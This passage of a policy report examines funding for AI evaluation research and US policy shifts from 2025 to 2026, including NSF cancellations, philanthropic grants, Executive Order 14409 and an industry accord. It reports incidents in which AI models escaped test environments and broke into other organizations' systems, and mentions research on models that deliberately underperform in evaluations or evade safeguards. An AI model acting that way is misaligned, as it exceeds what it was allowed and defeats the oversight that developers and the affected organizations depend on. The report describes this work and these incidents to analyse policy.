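The 2025 cancellations are a much clearer case. In April, NSF began to end grants that researchers were already spending, which it had seldom done. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reported that the first wave ended around 430 grants worth $328 million, including projects on detecting deepfakes and on AI itself. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had been at NSF since April 14, and several people told Nextgov/FCW that these officials were driving the cancellations.

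On April 18 NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, set out the agency's new priorities. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) explains that the agency terminated awards that did not fit these priorities, including awards on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. Researchers could not appeal. NSF reasoned that it had not accused them of breaking any terms, so there was nothing to dispute.

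By May 21, NSF had ended 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025), a newsletter item from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. Education in science and engineering lost 839 grants worth $888 million, and the social and economic sciences lost 320 worth $91 million.

Very little of this money was for testing AI. Nextgov/FCW counted nearly two dozen projects in the first wave on disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled equipment, and a cybersecurity scholarship program. If each was worth the average for that wave:

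- $328 million ÷ 430 grants = about $760,000 a grant;
- 24 grants × $760,000 = about $18 million.

Only some of those projects involved AI, and large education grants probably raise the average. But the count leaves out AI projects that officials canceled under other headings, such as work on bias. The AI testing research lost in that wave was therefore probably worth millions or the low tens of millions of dollars. That is a tiny part of the total but a lot for a field in which $10.9 million paid for eleven university projects.

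Some of the money came back after a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on June 23, 2025, and NSF reinstated the awards it covered. In September a judge hearing a suit by associations of teachers, engineers and university staff declined to block the cancellation of more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion (The Guardian, 2025). The totals also count the full value of each grant, though universities had presumably already spent part of it. DOGE claimed savings of $233 million from 402 grants, less than the $328 million in Nextgov/FCW's spreadsheet.

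Other losses do not appear in any list of canceled grants. NSF returned proposals that did not match its priorities, sometimes after outside experts had reviewed them. It also made fewer new awards, which hurts researchers in every subject, including those whose work the administration favors. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that new science grants have slowed to a trickle. It also reports that NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 over claims that researchers had not fully disclosed foreign funding.

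### University programs that continued

NSF still offered money for research on the social effects of AI. Its program on Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies gave more than $18 million to 44 teams in its first round, according to NSF. HigherGov's federal grant listing, *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2025), shows a new $12 million call for proposals, with AI as one of three subjects. NSF posted it on April 18, 2025, the same day as Panchanathan's statement. The call was about a third smaller than the first round, and it is weaker evidence than an award because NSF can still give out less than it advertised.

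The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a research group led by the University of Maryland, is stronger evidence of continuity. It started in May 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST. In July 2025, three months after the cancellations began, it announced seven more grants to its researchers and still described its purpose in terms of human rights (TRAILS, 2025). In August 2026 it gave over $515,000 to five teams. One is teaching students to evaluate AI, another is making autonomous drones safer, and a third is measuring how people express trust in AI.

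An institute with a large award from 2023 could thus keep distributing money through two years in which individual researchers lost theirs. The topics it funds may have shifted a little. Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* lists educational disparities among the topics of an earlier round, and the 2026 projects include help for local governments with AI policy. But each round has only five to seven grants, so the change may just reflect who applied.

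### Did two-thirds of safety money go to evaluation in 2024?

The field would have been badly exposed if philanthropists had put most of their AI safety money into evaluation just before the reversals. The claim that about two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on AI safety went to evaluation comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's public database then listed $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, and the writer assigned 68% of that, or about $19 million, to evaluations and benchmarks. The writer sorted the grants in a few hours, mostly by name alone, and warned that there were definitely errors.

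The year was not over, and the final figures were different. In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), the organization reported commitments of roughly $50 million to technical safety research. About $25 million of its technical spending was for better benchmarks of what AI agents can do. The share depends on what one divides by:

- $19 million ÷ $28 million = 68%, the forum post's figure for part of the year;
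- $25 million ÷ $50 million = 50%, from Open Philanthropy's own account of the full year;
- $25 million ÷ $168 million = 15%, if the total also includes security work and money for training people and building organizations.

The best description for 2024 is "about half of technical safety research." The two-thirds figure was a fair reading of an incomplete database, but it is not accurate for that year, and it was never a share of all AI safety spending.

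The forum post also reported that Open Philanthropy's other technical safety grants had fallen by over 80% since 2022, from $62 million to a projected $11 million. Open Philanthropy's later figures imply about $25 million for work other than agent benchmarks, which would be a fall closer to 60%, although the two sources may classify grants differently.

Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. When a funder runs a large call, spending on the subject rises for a year and then drops as the funder turns to something else. So evaluation's share would probably have fallen in 2025 whoever had won the presidential election.

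### Philanthropic spending after the reversals

Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 cites the California veto as a sign that governments had less interest in AI safety policy than in 2023, and mentions a better organized lobby against regulation. Open Philanthropy nevertheless concluded that it had been spending too slowly on technical research. Early in 2025, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, or $8 million a month, about twice the average monthly rate of 2024.

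Evaluation was still well represented among the call's 21 research areas. One area was control evaluations, which test whether developers' safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them. Another was tests of whether a model could deliberately perform badly during an evaluation to seem less dangerous. The organization also had a separate call open for better capability tests.

The organization later changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

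These totals do not separate evaluation from other work, so evaluation spending could have shrunk while the total grew. To fall below the $25 million of 2024, its share would have had to drop below about 7% in 2025 (25 ÷ 351) and below 2.5% in 2026 (25 ÷ 1,000). The grants that Coefficient Giving names make that unlikely. Epoch AI, which also runs benchmarks, received $68 million over three years, or nearly $23 million a year, up from an average of less than $9 million a year over the previous four years. Redwood Research, which pioneered control evaluations, was recommended for more than $70 million over two years. Evaluation is a substantial part of both groups' work, though not all of it.

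### Payers that publish little

The British government continued to buy evaluation research from outside groups after it renamed its institute in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's call from early that year listed several of the institute's schemes as other sources of funding, including a bounty for new evaluations and grants for wider AI safety research. Too few of the institute's contracts from before and after the renaming are known to show whether its yearly spending on this research rose or fell.

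Private investment is even harder to measure. Investors choose which deals to announce, and many firms sell testing alongside security or monitoring software, so a deal's value does not show how much of it will pay for evaluation. A few groups have moved from charitable to commercial funding. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit with Open Philanthropy's support and became a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. But it is only one firm, in a related field, and does not represent the evaluation market as a whole.

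Developers do not normally publish what they pay outside testers. The disclosures that California's SB 53 requires will eventually let outsiders count how much testing is done, but not what developers pay for it. Developers can also use evaluations without paying for them. Open Philanthropy reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the US and British governments were already using some of the agent benchmarks it had funded, to measure whether models could assist with cyberattacks or help create pandemics. Demand from developers can therefore grow even if they pay testers nothing.

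| Payer | Before the reversals | After | Sign of a fall | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, existing grants in all subjects | Cancellations rare | 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion canceled by May 21, 2025; some later reinstated | Yes, but only a small part concerned AI testing | COSSA |
| NSF, AI safety program | $10.9 million awarded | Archived; last deadline January 2024 | Lapsed before the revocation | NSF |
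| NSF, responsible technology program | Over $18 million in the first round | Call for $12 million in April 2025 | Smaller call | HigherGov |
| NSF and NIST, Maryland-led institute | $20 million in 2023 | Over $515,000 to five teams in August 2026 | No | TRAILS |
| UK institute, outside evaluation | Contract worth £2.3 million | New contract in July 2025 | None visible; no yearly total | Procurement notices |
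| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | $168 million in 2024 | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | No | Coefficient Giving |
| Private investors | No comparable total | No comparable total | Unknown | |
| Developers | Payments not public | Payments not public | Unknown | |

### Subjects that lost support and subjects that gained it

Funding totals don't show that funders' priorities changed. Several funders withdrew support for research on bias at about the same time. In NSF's first wave of grant cuts, a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information lost a grant, as did researchers helping people recognize deepfakes, according to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, which carries an Associated Press report. The earlier version of NIST's consortium agreement had strongly encouraged members to look for discriminatory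 behavior in AI models related to gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* (2025). The March 2025 version left this out. The British institute stopped its work on bias in the same period.

NSF's new rules still let researchers study people by race, sex or disability, but only if the research question requires it and the project fills an important gap and is not about widening participation in science. A test of whether a medical model makes more mistakes with one group of patients might qualify. But researchers have to guess whether an official would agree, and after watching colleagues lose grants midway, many would probably choose a safer subject.

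The growth in philanthropic money did not replace these losses. None of the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals concerns discrimination or fairness. The organization is mainly interested in catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as models that pursue goals nobody gave them. So a university group that tested hiring software for bias could not simply move its proposal from NSF to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety.

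Security researchers had more places to seek funding. In 2026 NSF and the Pentagon's DARPA announced a program called AI Forge, in collaboration with CAISI. According to NSF, university teams will work on making AI systems understandable to their operators, keeping them under human control, and helping them withstand deliberate attack. Representatives of AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies agreed on 15 research problems, which the program will revisit every six months. All three areas NSF described overlap with topics in Open Philanthropy's call from the previous year, so a group working on control evaluations could apply to both without changing what it studies.

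Nextgov/FCW found that the grants canceled in April 2025 included projects connected with NSF's CyberCorps scholarships. NSF later relaunched the scholarships as CyberAICorps and extended them to the security of AI systems. Students trained under the new version could become the testers that CAISI and the companies struggle to recruit.

Both philanthropists and governments funded more work on biological risks. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, which it counts separately from AI safety, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, though much of that money was not for testing AI. SecureBio, for example, had government contracts with both CAISI and the EU. Testing of foreign models also grew, but CAISI's own staff wrote the assessments of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, so this growth created less work for outside groups than the published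 reports might suggest.

### Researchers who named policy as the cause

The people with documented losses are mostly university researchers, and few of them tested frontier models. Casey Fiesler lost an NSF grant for work on AI literacy, or public understanding of AI, and received no official explanation, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). It is hard to establish the cause of a single loss like hers. The timing suggests the new priorities were responsible, but the administration said it wanted AI education. Sources told Nextgov/FCW that NSF was canceling other grants that fit its own goals.

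There is no well-documented case of an organization that evaluates frontier models closing, shrinking or changing its subject and publicly blaming a policy reversal. The trade press did report plenty of fear. Biometric Update reported that the layoffs expected at NIST in early 2025 included 74 postdoctoral researchers. It also quoted Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who said that federal support was being dismantled despite the talk of American leadership. The article did not name a company or research group that had lost a contract. The US institute came closest, since staff left and its budget was frozen, but it survived.

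The lack of public reports of losses doesn't necessarily mean that losses were small. Groups that hope for government contracts have little to gain from publicly accusing the government, and a small nonprofit may lose two people without announcing it. Counts of closures also miss groups that never formed. They would not include someone who planned in the summer of 2024 to start an auditing firm for SB 1047 but took a job at an AI company after the veto. The veto may have set the field back more through such decisions than through canceled work.

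Even so, the best-known groups did well. METR won a European contract for tests on loss of control, Epoch AI was roughly tripling its capacity in 2026, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face over several days. If the reversals had destroyed demand for frontier evaluation, at least one of these groups should have struggled to find money or work.

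### Why the cause is hard to show

NSF's cancellations are the best evidence that policy caused a loss, because NSF treated grants on different subjects differently in the same months and gave its reasons in writing. The timing also fits. *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* (Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami, 2025), a student project at George Washington University, found that NSF's spending by field was stable from 2018 to 2024. NSF then terminated more than 1,400 grants in May 2025 alone. The database the project used began collecting cases only in April 2025, so it cannot show how many grants NSF ended in February or March.

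The students' analysis is less helpful on why particular AI projects lost money. They searched 1,986 canceled grants for words related to diversity and flagged 68% of them, including 57% of those in computing. But NSF judges every proposal partly on its benefits to society, and researchers have often met that requirement by promising to involve more women or minority students, so the search could flag a project on secure software. The students also did not establish how many of NSF's surviving grants contain the same words, so it is unclear whether 57% is high, low or ordinary. In California, 264 of the 477 canceled grants had no flag, so the subject of the research cannot explain every decision.

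Philanthropic growth is even harder to interpret, because several things that could explain it happened in the same two years. Coefficient Giving says it spent more for two reasons. Its staff came to expect very powerful AI sooner, after rapid progress in models and fast growth in AI companies' revenue. They also expected new donors and wanted organizations to be ready to use the money. Coefficient Giving does not list the loss of government support as a reason, but it may still have influenced the decision. The organization's review of 2024 contrasted disappointing progress in policy with increasingly fruitful technical research, and a funder that has given up on policy is likely to put more into research.

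The reversals could also have both discouraged and encouraged private funding for evaluations. Fewer expected rules meant fewer official users for a test, which made funding it less worthwhile, but governments doing less also left more gaps for private funders to fill. The rise from $168 million to $351 million shows that the discouraging effect did not dominate, though it may still have limited the increase. Coefficient Giving might have spent even more on evaluation if SB 1047 had created a market for auditors.

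Faster model progress creates work for evaluators regardless of who governs. Open Philanthropy observed that new benchmarks regularly became obsolete soon after release. When every model solves every task in a benchmark, evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and someone has to build a harder one. Developers were also selling agents that act on their customers' computers, which gave them commercial reasons to find failures early. Both pressures grew between late 2024 and 2026, while governments were withdrawing demand, and the yearly totals combine all these effects.

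Comparing groups that depended on government money with groups that did not removes some of this confusion, because both faced the same progress in AI. Groups funded by philanthropists, such as Epoch AI and Redwood, grew, while university researchers who relied on NSF often lost grants or faced fewer new ones. But the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the funder from the effect of the subject, because researchers on misinformation and bias depended heavily on public money, while philanthropists favored catastrophic risks. The Maryland-led institute complicates the comparison further, because it studied trust and social effects with public money and still continued.

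The philanthropists' grantees were also less independent of government than their accounts suggest. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists national AI safety institutes' use of grantees' tests among the funder's main successes. These tests include Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark built at Stanford University, and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to test for biological risks. Developers built such tools partly for government testers, even when a foundation paid for them.

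These groups depend on one donor instead of on election results. Good Ventures and its adviser, Coefficient Giving, provide so much of the field's philanthropic money that Coefficient Giving has asked for other funders to correct its blind spots, and many of its grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source. If Good Ventures changed its priorities, organizations that the political reversals didn't harm could lose more in a year than AI testing has lost in total from NSF's cancellations.

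## Why did the US government ask for evaluation again in 2026, and for what kind?

Philanthropic funding kept frontier evaluators working while the federal government was withdrawing its demand for tests. In June 2026, the administration that had revoked Biden's AI order began to ask for evaluation again, mostly tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. It relied on classified work and nonbinding promises.

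Three events pushed the government to ask for evaluation again. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm over its hacking skills. From July, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems during tests. In November, voters who were worried about AI gave Democrats control of Congress. Only the alarm over Mythos came before Trump signed his order on testing in June, so the other two events cannot explain that order.

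### Mythos and a shortened draft

A preview version of Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in April, according to Tom's Hardware. These are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks. On June 2 it added another 150 organizations, Fortune (2026) reported.

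The restriction gave those partners time to repair their software. It also left a private company to choose who could use the best available tool for finding flaws, and rural hospitals and local utilities were unlikely to be among the first to get it.

The White House was already working on an order, but it pulled a draft on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the draft would reportedly have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days. The version Trump signed twelve days later asked for up to 30.

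The signed order does not name Mythos, but much of it deals with the problem Mythos had raised. It instructed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to help hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

The administration did not present the order as a change of mind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) praises Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". But Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls the order a striking departure from earlier White House rhetoric, which had described safety concerns as "hand-wringing". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

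### How Executive Order 14409 works

The third section of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up the testing:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified benchmarking process that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
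3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The agencies had 60 days to do their part, until August 1, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

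The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which can be well before the public release. Thirty days include about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for an outside evaluation of one risk. This is therefore a reasonable amount of time for cyber tests alone, provided the testers have their tools ready when the model arrives.

Biden's order covered models above 10^26 training operations, a number a developer can calculate in advance. Trump's order instead uses a model's measured hacking ability. This answers an objection Newsom raised to SB 1047, that a small, specialized model can be as dangerous as a large one. But a developer cannot know whether its model is covered without asking the agencies that hold the classified test. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would also fall outside the definition if it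 were poor at hacking.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers still cannot opt out of assessment by the NSA. That is right for models already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other user, but less convincing for unreleased models, because the order gives the agency no power to obtain them. Even if the NSA found a model extremely dangerous, the order would not allow the government to stop its release.

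The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST's director. NIST is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult before making a designation, and the order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had run cyber evaluations for two years.

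The White House finalized the voluntary framework for developers in August but, according to CBS News (2026), had still not published it on September 10. Outside evaluators therefore could not check what developers had agreed to, or adapt their own tests to what the government wanted to know. The first principle in Biden's order had called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" (Federal Register, 2023), but outsiders cannot repeat a classified test.

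| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations | Above a cyber threshold that the NSA's director sets |
| Who tests | Developers, with guidance from NIST; agencies develop their own tools | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
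| What the public sees | NIST's guidance; companies' reports stay confidential | The order; the benchmark is classified, and the framework was unpublished in September 2026 |
| Legal force for developers | Duty to report, under the Defense Production Act | None |
| How to undo it | A president revokes it, as Trump did in January 2025 | A president revokes it, or developers stop taking part |

The two orders are equally easy to revoke, but revoking the 2026 order would leave less for companies and universities to use. By October 2024 agencies had completed more than one hundred actions under Biden's order, according to the White House (2024), and companies could keep using the published guidance after Trump revoked the order. If a later president revoked the 2026 order, the NSA might keep its benchmark for its own purposes, but no company or university could continue the work.

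### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. On September 9, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to argue that AI systems can launch cyberattacks without people noticing. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST for guidelines on finding, tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

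Before the break-ins, government testers had mostly asked what a model could do if a person misused it. Afterward, officials also needed to know what a model might do on its own while developers tested it, and whether the test environment would contain it. These questions are close to the work on control evaluations that Open Philanthropy had funded in 2025.

Industry leaders added to the pressure. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump rejected the idea two days later and called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush legislation. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic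 sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The main legislative effort was under way before the break-ins were disclosed: Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft, which included federal audits, on June 4. The break-ins gave other members of Congress a concrete example and made it harder for the White House to do nothing.

### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

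- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all their reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

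The arrangement resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. It covers more than the June order because it includes biological and chemical risks as well as alignment. But the external auditor examines the company's controls and might not test any model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the audited companies will help decide what a good audit is.

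Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

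Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, describes the Force's task as coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead. That is not a regulator's task, and the Force's influence over the companies depends on their wish to stay on good terms with the president.

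On December 3, members of the Force met the signatories and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and are to announce by then how they will introduce the internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker promise than the one about auditors.

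The meeting left 19 working days until the end of December, one fewer than the EU's Code of Practice suggests for a public call for evaluators. Some signatories probably began their search in September, and large developers already knew the main evaluation groups. But a company that starts looking in December is more likely to hire a firm it already works with, such as an accounting or security consultancy, than a new specialist.

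### What the elections changed

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. The poll question combined AI with data centers, and someone who dislikes a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on testing models. The poll shows that AI had become a political problem, but it is much weaker evidence of demand for evaluation.

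The elections came too late to cause the June order or the September accord, though politicians may have acted because they expected to face worried voters. The elections will have a clearer effect on Congress, where Democrats will run the committees from January and Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could chair it again.

The new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's agreement, but they cannot easily pass a law against his wishes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats are also divided over who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, while some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The accord's deadlines fall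 on either side of the handover, so the new committees can start by asking whether six companies kept their promises.

### Who would test, and who could stop a release

Several proposals in Congress would require evaluation by law or strengthen the bodies that do it. H.R. 9363, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would write the center at NIST into law. Obernolte introduced it on June 18 with Republican and Democratic cosponsors. The House Science Committee approved it a week later, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the center by executive order but could still leave it without a permanent director.

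Funding is a weak point in the bill. The center was running partly on borrowed money, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, offered an amendment that would have authorized appropriations for it and the repayment of loans. Obernolte offered one to let the center hire enough technical experts. Both members withdrew their amendments, according to the House Science Committee. Members often withdraw amendments when they expect to settle a matter later, so the withdrawals do not mean that the committee opposed more money or staff. Another House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, opens with a section on the center.

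The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, contains the rules for developers. It uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the duties vary with the size of the developer. Developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the reviewing organizations. If a company's conduct presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development work.

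Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model of independent verification, likes the bill because it sets one public standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. The government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom's main criticism is that the government would have few ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe was close. This is a serious gap, since evaluators usually find problems that are well short of an emergency.

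Anthropic has written its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and report any imminent listed risk within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an interest in that last rule, because in June the administration restricted access to two of its models on national security grounds. Going before a judge would also give evaluators' evidence something like a public hearing, which the NSA's process does not.

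In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Like the original House draft, it would have overridden state laws. Cantwell's framework, released on October 7, asks for testing by both government and independent experts, and for audits before a developer releases a covered model. NIST would write the standards, and developers would have to give testers the access they need (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

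| Proposal | Who would test or review | Who could stop a model | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The center at NIST | Nobody; the bill concerns the center, not releases | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organizations | The commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July 2026; sponsors still revising it in November |
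| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft shared with members of Congress |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts | Not specified; audits would come before release | Outline published in October 2026 |

None of the House package had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act as still under revision and the question as likely to move to the new Democratic House. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January lapse, so their sponsors would have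 to reintroduce them. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their own outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Any legal duty would take time to start. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would first have to appoint the under secretary and license the first verifiers. Illinois allowed about 18 months between its governor's signature and the first audits. If Congress passed a federal law in mid-2027 and allowed as much time, the first federal audits would begin around the start of 2029.

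Even so, outside audits look like the part most likely to pass. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. The accord and several bills include outside audits, though their sponsors disagree about who may stop a model.

### Which outside researchers the new demand reaches

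The June order offers little to outside researchers. Agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The people who build or run a classified benchmark need security clearances, which excludes most university groups and many foreign researchers. The order also tells the White House budget office to look for existing federal grant programs that could support using AI to detect software vulnerabilities. Security researchers may gain from this, but the order provides no new money.

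The accord could create more work. Using the earlier guess that one audit occupies ten specialists for three months:

- 6 signatories × 1 auditor = 6 audits;
- 6 audits × 10 people × 0.25 years = 15 person-years.

This is as large as the lower estimates of the market that SB 1047 would have created, and it comes a year before the Illinois duty. But nobody can sue a company for hiring a weak auditor or ending the arrangement after one year. The reports go to a committee of the company's board, so other researchers will learn the results only if the company publishes them or a state law such as California's requires some disclosure.

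The money may not go to the people who test models. Large audit firms routinely check whether a company follows its own procedures, but judging whether a monitoring system would catch a model that tries to evade it requires the skills of groups such as METR and Redwood Research. If companies take "auditor or evaluator" to mean they can hire the cheaper kind, specialists may get only a subcontract.

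Researchers who lost support in 2025 gain almost nothing, because the order is about hacking and the accord's listed risks do not include discrimination. Cantwell's framework, which is only an outline, does ask for human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and for a way to challenge decisions. That would give people who test for bias a reason to expect customers.

### For and against classified tests

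A classified test has technical advantages. Its tasks, like UK AISI's private challenges in the o1 tests, are less likely to appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. The NSA can also draw on secret knowledge of how hostile states attack computer systems, so its tasks can resemble real operations more closely than public puzzles do. Keeping the results secret avoids publishing a ranking of models by hacking skill, which would be useful to criminals.

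Developers are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if the government protects their trade secrets. Because the system is voluntary, the government has to offer terms that companies will accept, and the June order promises confidentiality and limits on use.

The drawback is that errors stay hidden. Readers of the 2024 summary on o1 could see that the two institutes' rankings differed. If the NSA's benchmark gives a wrong result for a model, perhaps because its testers set up the tools badly, no second team will contradict it. The label also determines which models participating developers offer to the government first. An official could quietly raise the threshold to please a developer or lower it to trouble one, and outsiders would have no record to check.

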